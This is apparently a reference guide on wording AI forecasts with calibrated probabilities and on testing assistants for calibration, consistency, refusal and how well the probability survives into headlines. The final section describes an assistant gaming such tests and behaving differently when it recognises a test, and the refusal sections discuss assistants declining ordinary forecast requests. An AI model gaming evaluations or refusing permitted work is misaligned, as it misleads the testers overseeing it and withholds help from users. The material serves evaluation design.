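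The gain in accuracy may not carry over to forecasts. Kim and colleagues assigned the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The first-person hedges probably helped by prompting people to check, since participants searched the internet themselves more often after a hedged answer. Readers who check a forecast this way can find other forecasts but not the result, which isn't known yet.

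Hedges are more useful when they appear on the answers most likely to be wrong. In an experiment reported in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), hedging only the wrong replies cut people's acceptance of them from 59% to 34% and hardly affected acceptance of the correct ones. When only 69% of the hedged replies were wrong, acceptance of the correct replies that were hedged fell from 87% to 49%. "I'm not sure" is true of every forecast, so it doesn't help readers decide which forecasts to discount. A probability, such as 16% or 60%, shows them how much confidence to place in each one.

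Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of design advice based partly on Kim and colleagues' work, suggests combining the first person with a percentage, as in "I am 60% confident that…", and warns that such measures can backfire. This phrase is a good way to mark an estimate as the assistant's own, but an editor can cut it from the front of a sentence, so "My estimate is a 60% chance of…" is safer.

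One probability for the whole forecast is also better than several for its parts. According to *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual words made people agree with an AI more often but didn't help them spot its errors. Marking uncertainty once for the whole output made them less confident in their own final answers.

### Four requests, reworded

The weak and better answers below are examples written for this reference. The football clubs, their odds and the probabilities of a military strike are invented.

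**The bitcoin prompt.** A weak answer to September's request for a "definitive closing price" would be "Bitcoin will close 2026 at $96,500, driven by institutional demand, though crypto markets remain volatile." The caveat is easy to cut and gives no idea of how far the price might move. A better answer would be:

> With bitcoin at about $79,000 on 6 September 2026, its past swings suggest an 80% chance that it ends the year between $50,000 and $115,000. It has about a 10% chance of ending above $115,000 and the same chance of ending below $50,000.

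This fits the prompt's length limit and the analyst's role. The second sentence is there because a headline writer may take the top of the range and write that bitcoin "could hit $115,000". The range partly allows for a crash, but by 5 December bitcoin had fallen below it. Careful wording warns readers that the result may fall outside the range, but it doesn't make the forecast right.

If the user then says "just give me one number", the assistant can answer, "$79,000, today's price, because a rise and a fall are about equally likely, but there's only about a one-in-four chance that the price will end up within 10% of that." If the user publishes only "$79,000", readers are unlikely to buy because of it.

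**A close Senate race.** "Peltola is likely to win, but it's close and anything can happen" is weak because no result could contradict it. Using the market odds that Voting Monitor showed, an assistant could have written:

> On 1 November 2026, betting markets gave Mary Peltola about a three-in-four chance of winning Alaska's Senate race, so Dan Sullivan would win about one time in four.

Peltola's polling lead of 46% to 43% belongs in a separate sentence from her chance of winning, since readers easily confuse that chance with a share of the vote. "Three in four" is probably harder to mistake for a vote share than "74%". The assistant can meet the request for one number by answering, "About 74%, and that's Peltola's chance of winning, not her share of the vote."

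**A football match.** Someone who asks for the score of Saturday's match between Rovers and United mostly wants some fun. "Rovers will win 2–1" is short but hides how unlikely any exact score is. This is nearly as short:

> Rovers are favourites, with a 46% chance at Friday's odds. A 2–1 win is a fair guess at the score, with about a 9% chance.

The request for one number has a catch. Suppose Rovers average 1.5 goals in such matches and United 1.1, and that each team's goals follow a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of independent events. The chance of a 1–1 draw is then

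(1.5 × e^(−1.5)) × (1.1 × e^(−1.1)) ≈ 0.12.

The most likely score is 1–1, but Rovers have a 46% chance of winning and a draw has only a 26% chance. Their chance of winning is divided among 1–0, 2–0, 2–1 and many other scores. An assistant that names 1–1 should therefore add that Rovers are the favourites, or a reader will think it expects a draw.

**The date of a military strike.** In late February, a weak answer would have been "Most signs point to the weekend of 7 March, although nobody can know for certain." A better one would have been:

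> As of 25 February 2026, I estimate from public reports a 40% chance that the United States bombs targets inside Iran by 15 March, and no single day has more than about a 5% chance.

The 40% is the most useful single number. If the user insists on a day, the assistant can say "28 February has perhaps a 5% chance, slightly more than any other day." The strikes did begin on 28 February. Someone could still have shared a screenshot of that sentence as a successful prediction, but the screenshot would have included the 5%.

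### What careful wording costs

The better answers are all longer than a bare prediction, though none has more than two sentences. The extra words are hardest to justify when the user is asking for fun and doesn't want a lecture on probability. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study were also less willing to use a system that kept saying it was unsure. For a football score, one short phrase such as "about a 9% chance" is enough. If the user asks for ten scores, the assistant can say once that each has roughly a one-in-ten chance.

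An assistant that has stated a probability can usually leave out boilerplate such as "This is not financial advice" and "markets are unpredictable". These statements apply equally to every price forecast, so an editor loses no information by cutting them. They also resemble the vague statements that reduced trust the most in van der Bles and colleagues' experiments.

A percentage can also look more exact than it is. Some of Kent's colleagues made this objection to his scale, and one accused him of giving language "a bogus precision". Rounding is a partial answer, and it costs very little accuracy. If the assistant believes the chance is p and states q, it should expect a Brier score of

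p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The second term is the amount rounding adds to the Brier score. Stating 65% instead of 63% adds 0.0004, and rounding to the nearest five points never adds more than about 0.0006. An assistant that might answer 58% in one conversation and 63% in the next can say "about 60%" without losing accuracy. Near 0% and 100%, rounding can mislead more than the Brier score shows, because a 1% risk and a 5% risk may call for different decisions.

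People also get used to numbers. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that, between 2004 and 2011, wrote its forecasts in tenths, such as "very unlikely (1/10)". Staff resisted at first because percentages might look like scientific measurements, but they came to accept the numbers and paid more attention to the judgements behind them.

The strongest objection is that publishers will drop the uncertainty anyway. Sometimes they will, as NDTV did in its World Cup headline, and no wording can stop a headline writer from naming the predicted winner without the probability.

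But the same article did print Copilot's percentage, and Daodu's October article on bitcoin included ChatGPT's probabilities. Publishers sometimes keep a probability if the answer contains one, and the evidence from health news suggests they rarely add a caveat the source left out. The wording also helps the many users who never publish anything. If an outlet turns "a 16% chance" into "will win", anyone who sees the original answer can tell that the outlet made the change.

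## How to test calibration, refusal and framing

Most published tests of AI forecasting measure how accurate a model's probabilities are. Writers often ask for something other than a probability, so an assistant can do well on these tests and still give answers that mislead readers. A full test also has to cover when the assistant declines to answer and how much of its answer remains after someone shortens it. Researchers have published methods for parts of the test described here, and the rest is a proposal.

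| Part | Published methods | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Questions with unknown answers, the split Brier score, range coverage, comparison with market prices | Asking in the wording that writers use |
| Consistency | Checks that related probabilities fit together | Adding up all the teams in a tournament |
| Refusal | Refusal rates, false refusals | Swapping parties, a fixed script for pressing, scoring a refusal as a base rate |
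| Framing | None for forecasts, only related experiments | Single-sentence, headline and reader tests |
| Overall score | Different credit for different kinds of refusal | The scorecard |

### Asking the questions

The questions should still be open when the assistant answers them, so that it can't find the result anywhere. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) describes a faster method. It sets 287 questions as of 1 July 2026 and lets the models search only pages that a filter has judged to be older than that date. Scores are available immediately, but they are less reliable if the filter lets newer pages through.

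Testers should also vary the wording, because Nel told the models to be calibrated, which few journalists do. A tester could ask each question in two separate conversations, once with a neutral request for a probability and once in words from a published article, such as Daodu's "one number and your main reasons". If the second answer has no probability, the tester asks for one and records that the assistant didn't volunteer it. The two probabilities should be about the same, since the change in wording adds no information about the event.

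A model's answers will differ a little by chance, so each prompt needs repeating. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), a small Qwen model's probabilities moved by 6 points on average when the researchers ran it again, even though each forecast was already the median of five attempts. Larger models can be steadier. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B each question five times and got the same answer every time for 95% of the questions. Repeats reduce this noise, but 100 questions asked five times each still provide only 100 outcomes to check the forecasts against.

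### Splitting the Brier score

A Brier score mixes up two skills, and a standard formula separates them. Put forecasts with the same stated probability into groups. Group k has n_k of the N forecasts, a stated probability p_k, and a share o_k of events that happened. The share of all events that happened is ō. Then

Brier score = Σ (n_k/N)(p_k − o_k)² − Σ (n_k/N)(o_k − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

The first term is the calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. The second is resolution, which is large if the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Higher resolution lowers the score, and lower scores are better. The last term depends only on the questions.

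Suppose an assistant gives 100 events a 70% chance and 60 of them happen, and gives another 100 events a 20% chance and 20 of them happen. Overall, 40% of the events happen. The calibration error is 0.005, the resolution is 0.04 and the uncertainty is 0.24, so the Brier score is 0.005 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.205.

Li and colleagues applied the formula to a Claude Opus model's forecasts of Polymarket questions. For the later questions, the calibration error was 0.012, the resolution 0.034 and the last term 0.215, for a Brier score of 0.193. Perfect calibration would have lowered the score only to 0.181. The model's main weakness was in distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones, and wording its confidence more carefully wouldn't fix that.

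A chatbot can also rank well on one measure and poorly on another. Of the four chatbots in the World Cup study by Ding and colleagues, Gemini had the smallest calibration error for its favourites but the worst Brier score.

### How many forecasts are enough

If an assistant gives 100 independent events a 70% chance and is perfectly calibrated, the share that happens has a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046,

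or about 4.6 percentage points. Any result from about 61% to 79% is therefore compatible with perfect calibration. To have an 80% chance of noticing that events given 70% really happen 65% of the time, a tester needs about 680 forecasts at that one probability.

Related events make this worse. A national swing moves many Senate races together, and a crash takes most cryptocurrencies down at once. The formula that showed ten chatbots are worth barely more than one forecaster also applies here. If the outcomes of 100 events have a correlation of only 0.05, they are worth about 17 independent events, and the standard error rises to 11 points. A test should therefore spread its questions over many subjects and weeks.

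A small group of forecasts can reveal a large error without measuring it precisely. Claude Opus 4.5 gave 20 of the events in Nel's questions a chance of 90% or more, and 14 of them happened. A calibrated forecaster would have expected 19, and would do this badly only about once in 2,000 tries. But the true share of such forecasts that come true could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%.

Chance can also make a well-calibrated forecaster look miscalibrated. Wang and colleagues sorted forecasts into ten groups and averaged the gaps between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. GPT-6 Astra's average gap was 0.058 and Claude Opus 5.5's was 0.110, although their overall accuracy was almost the same. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with 287 forecasts spread evenly over the ten groups would have an average gap of about 0.06 by chance alone. So GPT-6 Astra's gap is no evidence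 of miscalibration, but Claude's probably is.

A tester can tell two assistants apart more easily by giving both the same questions and averaging the differences in their scores on each question, because hard questions then affect both alike. Li and colleagues found Brier scores of 0.183 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.192 for Opus 4.6, with overlapping margins of error. When they averaged the differences on each question, Opus 4.6 was worse by 0.009, with a margin of error from 0.001 to 0.017. The gap was only just detectable even with 1,501 shared questions.

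### Ranges and market prices

If an assistant's 80% ranges are well calibrated, about 80 out of 100 independent ranges should contain the result, with a standard error of 4. If only 69 did, that would be a clear sign that the ranges are too narrow.

Coverage alone is easy to fake, though. An assistant could give absurdly wide ranges for eight questions and absurdly narrow ones for two, and hit 80% exactly. Xu and colleagues name the pinball loss as a common score for forecasts of this type. For the two ends of an 80% range, it comes down to

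score = width of the range + 10 × distance by which the result missed it,

up to a constant factor, and lower is better. Suppose bitcoin ends 2026 at $44,000. A range of $50,000 to $115,000, given in September, would score 65,000 + 10 × 6,000 = 125,000. A range running from the lowest to the highest of the 11 single-number answers published that month, $84,500 to $105,480, would score about 426,000.

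If a question has a market, the tester should record the market price when the assistant answers. Wang and colleagues used the price about a minute before their cutoff. On the 54 questions with a market, six of the eight models came close to the market, and the best three scored slightly better than it.

Fifty-four questions can't show that a model beats the market. Suppose the market gives events about a 50% chance, the assistant's probability always differs by 5 points, and the assistant's probability is always exactly right. Its average advantage in Brier score is 0.05² = 0.0025. The difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.05, so the advantage takes about 1,600 questions to reach two standard errors. A small test can show that an assistant is much worse than the market, but it can hardly ever show that the assistant is better.

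### Checks that need no outcomes

Year-end prices and elections take months to resolve, but some mistakes show up immediately. If an assistant gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning in one conversation and a 55% chance of not winning in another, at least one answer is wrong. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned ten such rules into a test. They include:

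- The probabilities of an event and its negation must sum to 1.
- Two wordings of the same question must get the same probability.
- If A implies B, A can't be more likely than B.
- The chance of A, times the chance of B if A happens, must equal the chance of both.

They measured each failure by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers. For an event given probability a and its negation given b, it is

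−2 × ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

This is zero when a + b = 1. Answers of 50% and 60% give 0.01, which the researchers chose as the threshold for failing. Answers of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points away from 100%, but they give 0.057 because a difference of a few points matters more near 0% or 100%. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation check on more than half of the questions.

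Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 newer models on the next day's return of unnamed stocks. They asked about 14 overlapping events, each in its own conversation, and calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting at the model's probabilities across all 14. In one case, a model put the chances of two neighbouring ranges at 40% and 38.33%, but the chance of the combined range at 81.67% instead of 78.33%. A trader could have guaranteed a profit of about 1.1 cents for each dollar staked. The average profit ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, while the models' Brier scores differed by only about 0.02.

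Andrews and Sarkar also added irrelevant remarks to the prompts for GPT-OSS-120B. A user's gut feeling that the chance was about 70% was among the remarks that most increased inconsistency in the answers, and even a mention of a phone battery at 70% had an effect. Writers often mention a hunch or say they own the coin they're asking about, so a test should include prompts with such remarks.

When the model got all 14 questions in one prompt, the inconsistency almost disappeared. This may also be why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent consistency for most models on chains of questions, such as whether bitcoin will end 2026 above $200,000 and above $220,000. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) says inconsistency is the norm when a model gets each question separately, as happens when different writers ask. A tester should therefore use a new conversation for every question.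 For a demanding test, they could ask for each of the 48 World Cup teams' chances of winning in a separate conversation and check how far the total is from 100%.

A forecast can pass these consistency checks and still be wrong. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain every share will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is perfectly consistent. The link between consistency and accuracy also varies by check. In tests by Paleka and colleagues, forecasters' errors on the conditional check had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. The tests covered few forecasters, and stronger models tend to do better on both consistency and accuracy anyway.

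A developer also can't improve a forecaster much by forcing its answers to agree. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's probabilities to satisfy particular consistency checks, and its accuracy didn't reliably improve. If one of two conflicting forecasts is right, adjusting both to agree makes the right one worse. Consistency checks are best used to find bad answers early, especially in forecasts for dates years away.

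### Counting refusals

To test refusals, the tester first needs the share of forecasts that the assistant declines on each topic, because an average can hide a pattern. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol, for example, declined some of Wang and colleagues' questions, mostly political ones. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) reports refusal rates from 0.8% for Llama 3.1 405B to 4.3% for GPT-4o. One prompt, which told the models not to forecast if they believed they couldn't, accounted for 38% of all refusals.

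*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the largest test of whether models decline when they should, combines 20 sets of questions, with more than 35,000 that have no definite answer because they lack information, rest on a false premise or ask about something unknown. Its main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstains. It also measures precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, to detect a model that declines everything. The models tested, most of them from 2024, did poorly on many of the sets, and training in step-by-step reasoning made them worse at abstaining. They often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer, so a tester should score only the final answer, which is what a writer will copy.

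AbstentionBench needs changes before it can test forecasts. Some of its questions are about future events, and the correct response to these is to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues define abstaining broadly enough to include answers that communicate uncertainty, so "I can't predict that" and "Spain has a 16% chance" could both pass, although only the second is a forecast. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, also has an "unknowable future" category in which refusing is the correct answer, which is appropriate for lottery numbers but not for elections.

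A forecast test needs at least three labels for answers: a forecast with a probability, a flat prediction and a refusal. It also needs some questions that deserve a forecast and some that deserve a refusal. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) does this by using each multiple-choice question twice, once with the right answer among the options and once without it, so it is clear when a model wrongly declines the first version or wrongly answers the second. A forecasting test could pair a request for bitcoin's price range next Friday with a request for a price target for a coin launched yesterday.

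Most of these tests use a second model as a judge to sort the answers, and its mistakes matter when refusals are rare. The judge in AbstentionBench agreed with human labels 88% of the time. If a judge mislabels 12% of refusals and 12% of other answers, and the assistant refuses 4% of questions, the measured refusal rate will be about 15%. People should check a sample of the answers themselves and use it to correct the rate.

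To test whether an assistant treats parties alike, a tester can ask the same question about the Democrat and the Republican in each race, in separate conversations, and compare how often it refuses. The tester needs about 200 questions per party to have a good chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates of 10% and 20%. The same method works for two football teams or two banks. The tester should also compare caveats, because an assistant might answer both questions but warn users about only one candidate's chances.

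To test how an assistant responds to pressure, the tester needs a fixed script, such as three follow-ups that demand a single answer and contain no new facts. The tester should record the label after each turn and any change in the stated probability, not just whether the assistant kept refusing, because answers can improve and then get worse. When the Jerusalem Post pressed Claude about Iran, Claude went from refusing to giving probabilities, which was better, and then named a weekend without a probability, which was worse.

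### A refusal should score no better than a base rate

If a test ignores the questions an assistant declines, the assistant can raise its score by declining the hard ones. Wang and colleagues scored each model only on the questions it answered. On their scale, where always saying 50% earns 50 points, the models averaged 63 on health and 49 on culture, so skipping culture would have raised most of their scores. Comparing two models only on questions that both answered removes the unfairness but leaves the refusals out of the result. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) proposes reporting the score on answered questions next to the abstention rate, which leaves readers to combine the two.

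Giving refusals a fixed score can also reward the assistant for refusing when the outcome is uncertain. An honest forecast of probability p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p). If a refusal scores 0.20, the assistant does better by refusing whenever p is between about 28% and 72%. That range includes every close election, where readers most need to hear that the race is close.

The solution is to score a refusal as if the assistant had stated the base rate b. As with rounding, stating b instead of its own estimate p adds (b − p)² to its expected score, so refusing never beats an honest answer. If the assistant knows nothing beyond the base rate, refusing and answering score the same, and a small extra penalty for refusing makes stating the base rate the better choice. The penalty is fair because a refusal doesn't give the user even the base rate. It shouldn't apply to questions that deserve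 a refusal, such as whether a named bank will fail.

Factual questions allow a different rule. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses one in which models should abstain if their chance of being right is below a threshold, and abstaining earns credit equal to that threshold. With a threshold of 50%, a guess with a 30% chance of being right scores less on average than abstaining. That is sensible for trivia, but for forecasts the rule has the same flaw as OpenAI's ranking of answers, because it would rule out naming a World Cup favourite whose chance of winning is below 50%.

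### Will the probability survive?

Nobody seems to have published a framing test for chatbot forecasts. The closest work is Belem and colleagues' experiments, in which models rewrote scientific findings as news, and Westwood and colleagues' research on how readers understand election forecasts. Three tests could build on these studies.

In the single-sentence test, the tester takes each sentence that mentions an outcome, reads it alone, and checks whether it contains the event, the probability, the date and the source. The football answer suggested earlier does only moderately well. "Rovers are favourites, with a 46% chance at Friday's odds" keeps the probability and the source, though "Friday" will soon be ambiguous. "A 2–1 win is a fair guess at the score, with about a 9% chance" has a probability, but no date, source or winner's name.

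The headline test is closer to what happens in a newsroom. The tester gives the whole answer to a second model, without mentioning the test, and asks for a headline of at most 12 words and a two-sentence summary. The tester then counts how many headlines and summaries keep the probability, how many keep only a vague hedge, and how many state the outcome without any hedge. Because models differ in how they change the certainty of a prediction, the test should use several models and compare some of their work with that of human editors. A version that asks for the most clickable headline is also useful, since many real headlines are written to get clicks.

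Neither test measures what people understand, so the tester also shows each headline or answer to a group of readers, asks how likely they now think the event is, and compares the average estimates for different wordings of the same forecast. If readers' estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, 400 readers for each wording give an average with a standard error of 1.25 points. The averages shouldn't be expected to match the stated chance exactly, because people shown an 87% chance of winning in Westwood and colleagues' experiment put it at only 70% on average.

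The reader test can also measure bad framing in the same unit as bad forecasting, the Brier score. If the true chance is 16% and readers come away believing 60%, their expected Brier score is worse by (0.60 − 0.16)² ≈ 0.19 than if they had believed 16%. Differences in forecasting skill between current assistants are almost never that large.

### Two assistants on one scorecard

Rankings of assistants can depend heavily on how evaluators combine these measurements. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents refrain from acting when they should, shows this for 17 models. Some agents avoided a harmful action but never told the user that they had stopped, which counts as a failure in the main ranking. Giving this behavior half credit barely changed the order, but with full credit Kimi K2.5 gained 24 points and the correlation with the original ranking fell to 0.81.

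The figures below are invented. Assistant A forecasts well but states its predictions flatly, and assistant B refuses most requests. Base rates alone would score 0.22 on the 200 questions that deserve a forecast, and market prices would score 0.16.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Answered, of 200 questions that deserve a forecast | 200 | 60 |
| Brier score on the questions it answered | 0.170 | 0.120 |
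| Brier score on all 200, with base rates for refusals | 0.170 | 0.197 |
| Refused, of 20 questions that deserve a refusal | 4 | 20 |
| Headlines that kept the probability | 15% | 90% |

B appears to be the better forecaster in the second row only because it chose easier questions. A also scored 0.12 on those 60 questions. The third row corrects for the difference in difficulty.

Each part then needs a scale from 0 to 100. For accuracy, 0 is the base rates' score and 100 is the market's, so A gets 83 and B gets 38. Refusal can use the formula in *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report*, which averages the share of unanswerable questions that the model refused and the share of answerable questions that it didn't. A gets (20 + 100)/2 = 60 and B gets (100 + 30)/2 = 65. An assistant that refused everything would get 50, as would one that refused nothing. The framing score is the percentage of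 headlines that kept the probability, which is 15 for A and 90 for B.

| How the parts are combined | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 53 | 64 |
| Accuracy 60%, refusal 20%, framing 20% | 65 | 54 |
| Equal weights, with B's refusals counted as framing failures | 53 | 43 |

With refusal fixed at 20%, A wins if accuracy gets more than about 51% of the total weight. The last row shows that the choice of denominator can matter as much as the weights. B kept the probability in 54 headlines, which is 90% of its 60 answers but only 27% of the 200 requests.

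A less arbitrary method is to ask who receives the forecast. Suppose A's probabilities are calibrated, but its headlines leave readers 20 percentage points too confident. That adds 0.2² = 0.04 to those readers' score, making it 0.21, barely better than the 0.22 from base rates. People who see A's full answer still get 0.17. If B's headlines convey its forecasts accurately, and readers use the base rate when B refuses, everyone who relies on B gets 0.197. A is then better as long as fewer than about two thirds of its audience see only the headline. The share is probably higher for forecasts that news sites publish, so B would be better there, although an assistant with A's forecasts and B's wording would easily beat both.

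This method leaves out the 20 questions that an assistant should refuse to answer, and a single answer that starts a bank run could matter more than every other result in the table. A tester should publish the separate results next to any total.

### How an assistant could game the test

The simplest trick is to answer 50% to every question. Paleka and colleagues note that this passes the negation check, and it also looks well calibrated if about half of the events happen. But its resolution is zero, its Brier score is 0.25, and its probabilities for the 48 teams in the World Cup add up to 2,400%. Always stating the overall base rate is harder to detect. On 300 Polymarket questions, of which 22% resolved "yes", a constant forecast of 22% would have scored 58.4 on Wang and colleagues' scale, and three models without search scored 59 to 61. A test should therefore report skill relative to the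 base rate and include many questions where the base rate is a poor guide.

An assistant can get an excellent accuracy score by copying prediction-market prices. This is good service if the assistant names the market, so a test shouldn't penalize it, but the test shouldn't count it as forecasting skill either. Wang and colleagues blocked 14 prediction-market domains, and a tester can also include questions that no market covers. To detect copying, a tester can tell the assistant that the market price is 40% in half of the conversations and 60% in the other half. If its average forecast is 18 points higher in the 60% group, it is giving the price a weight of 90%. The assistant shouldn't be able to search during this experiment, because it may find the real price.

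A developer could also train an assistant to pass the framing tests by putting a date, a source and a percentage in every sentence. Any sentence could then be quoted in a headline without misleading readers, but few people would want to read the answers. Readers in the reader test should also rate how useful and readable each answer is.

The hardest problem is an assistant that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Many published prompts are easy to recognise. Ding and colleagues told the chatbots that they were in a research study, and Andrews and Sarkar asked only for a probability in a machine-readable format. A tester can put the same questions in both styles, through the ordinary app, and compare how often the assistant refuses or gives a probability. A large difference would suggest that the assistant recognises tests but wouldn't prove it, because the format itself can change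 an answer. Developers can also compare test results with how the assistant handles real requests for forecasts. Outsiders have only the conversations that writers choose to publish in full.
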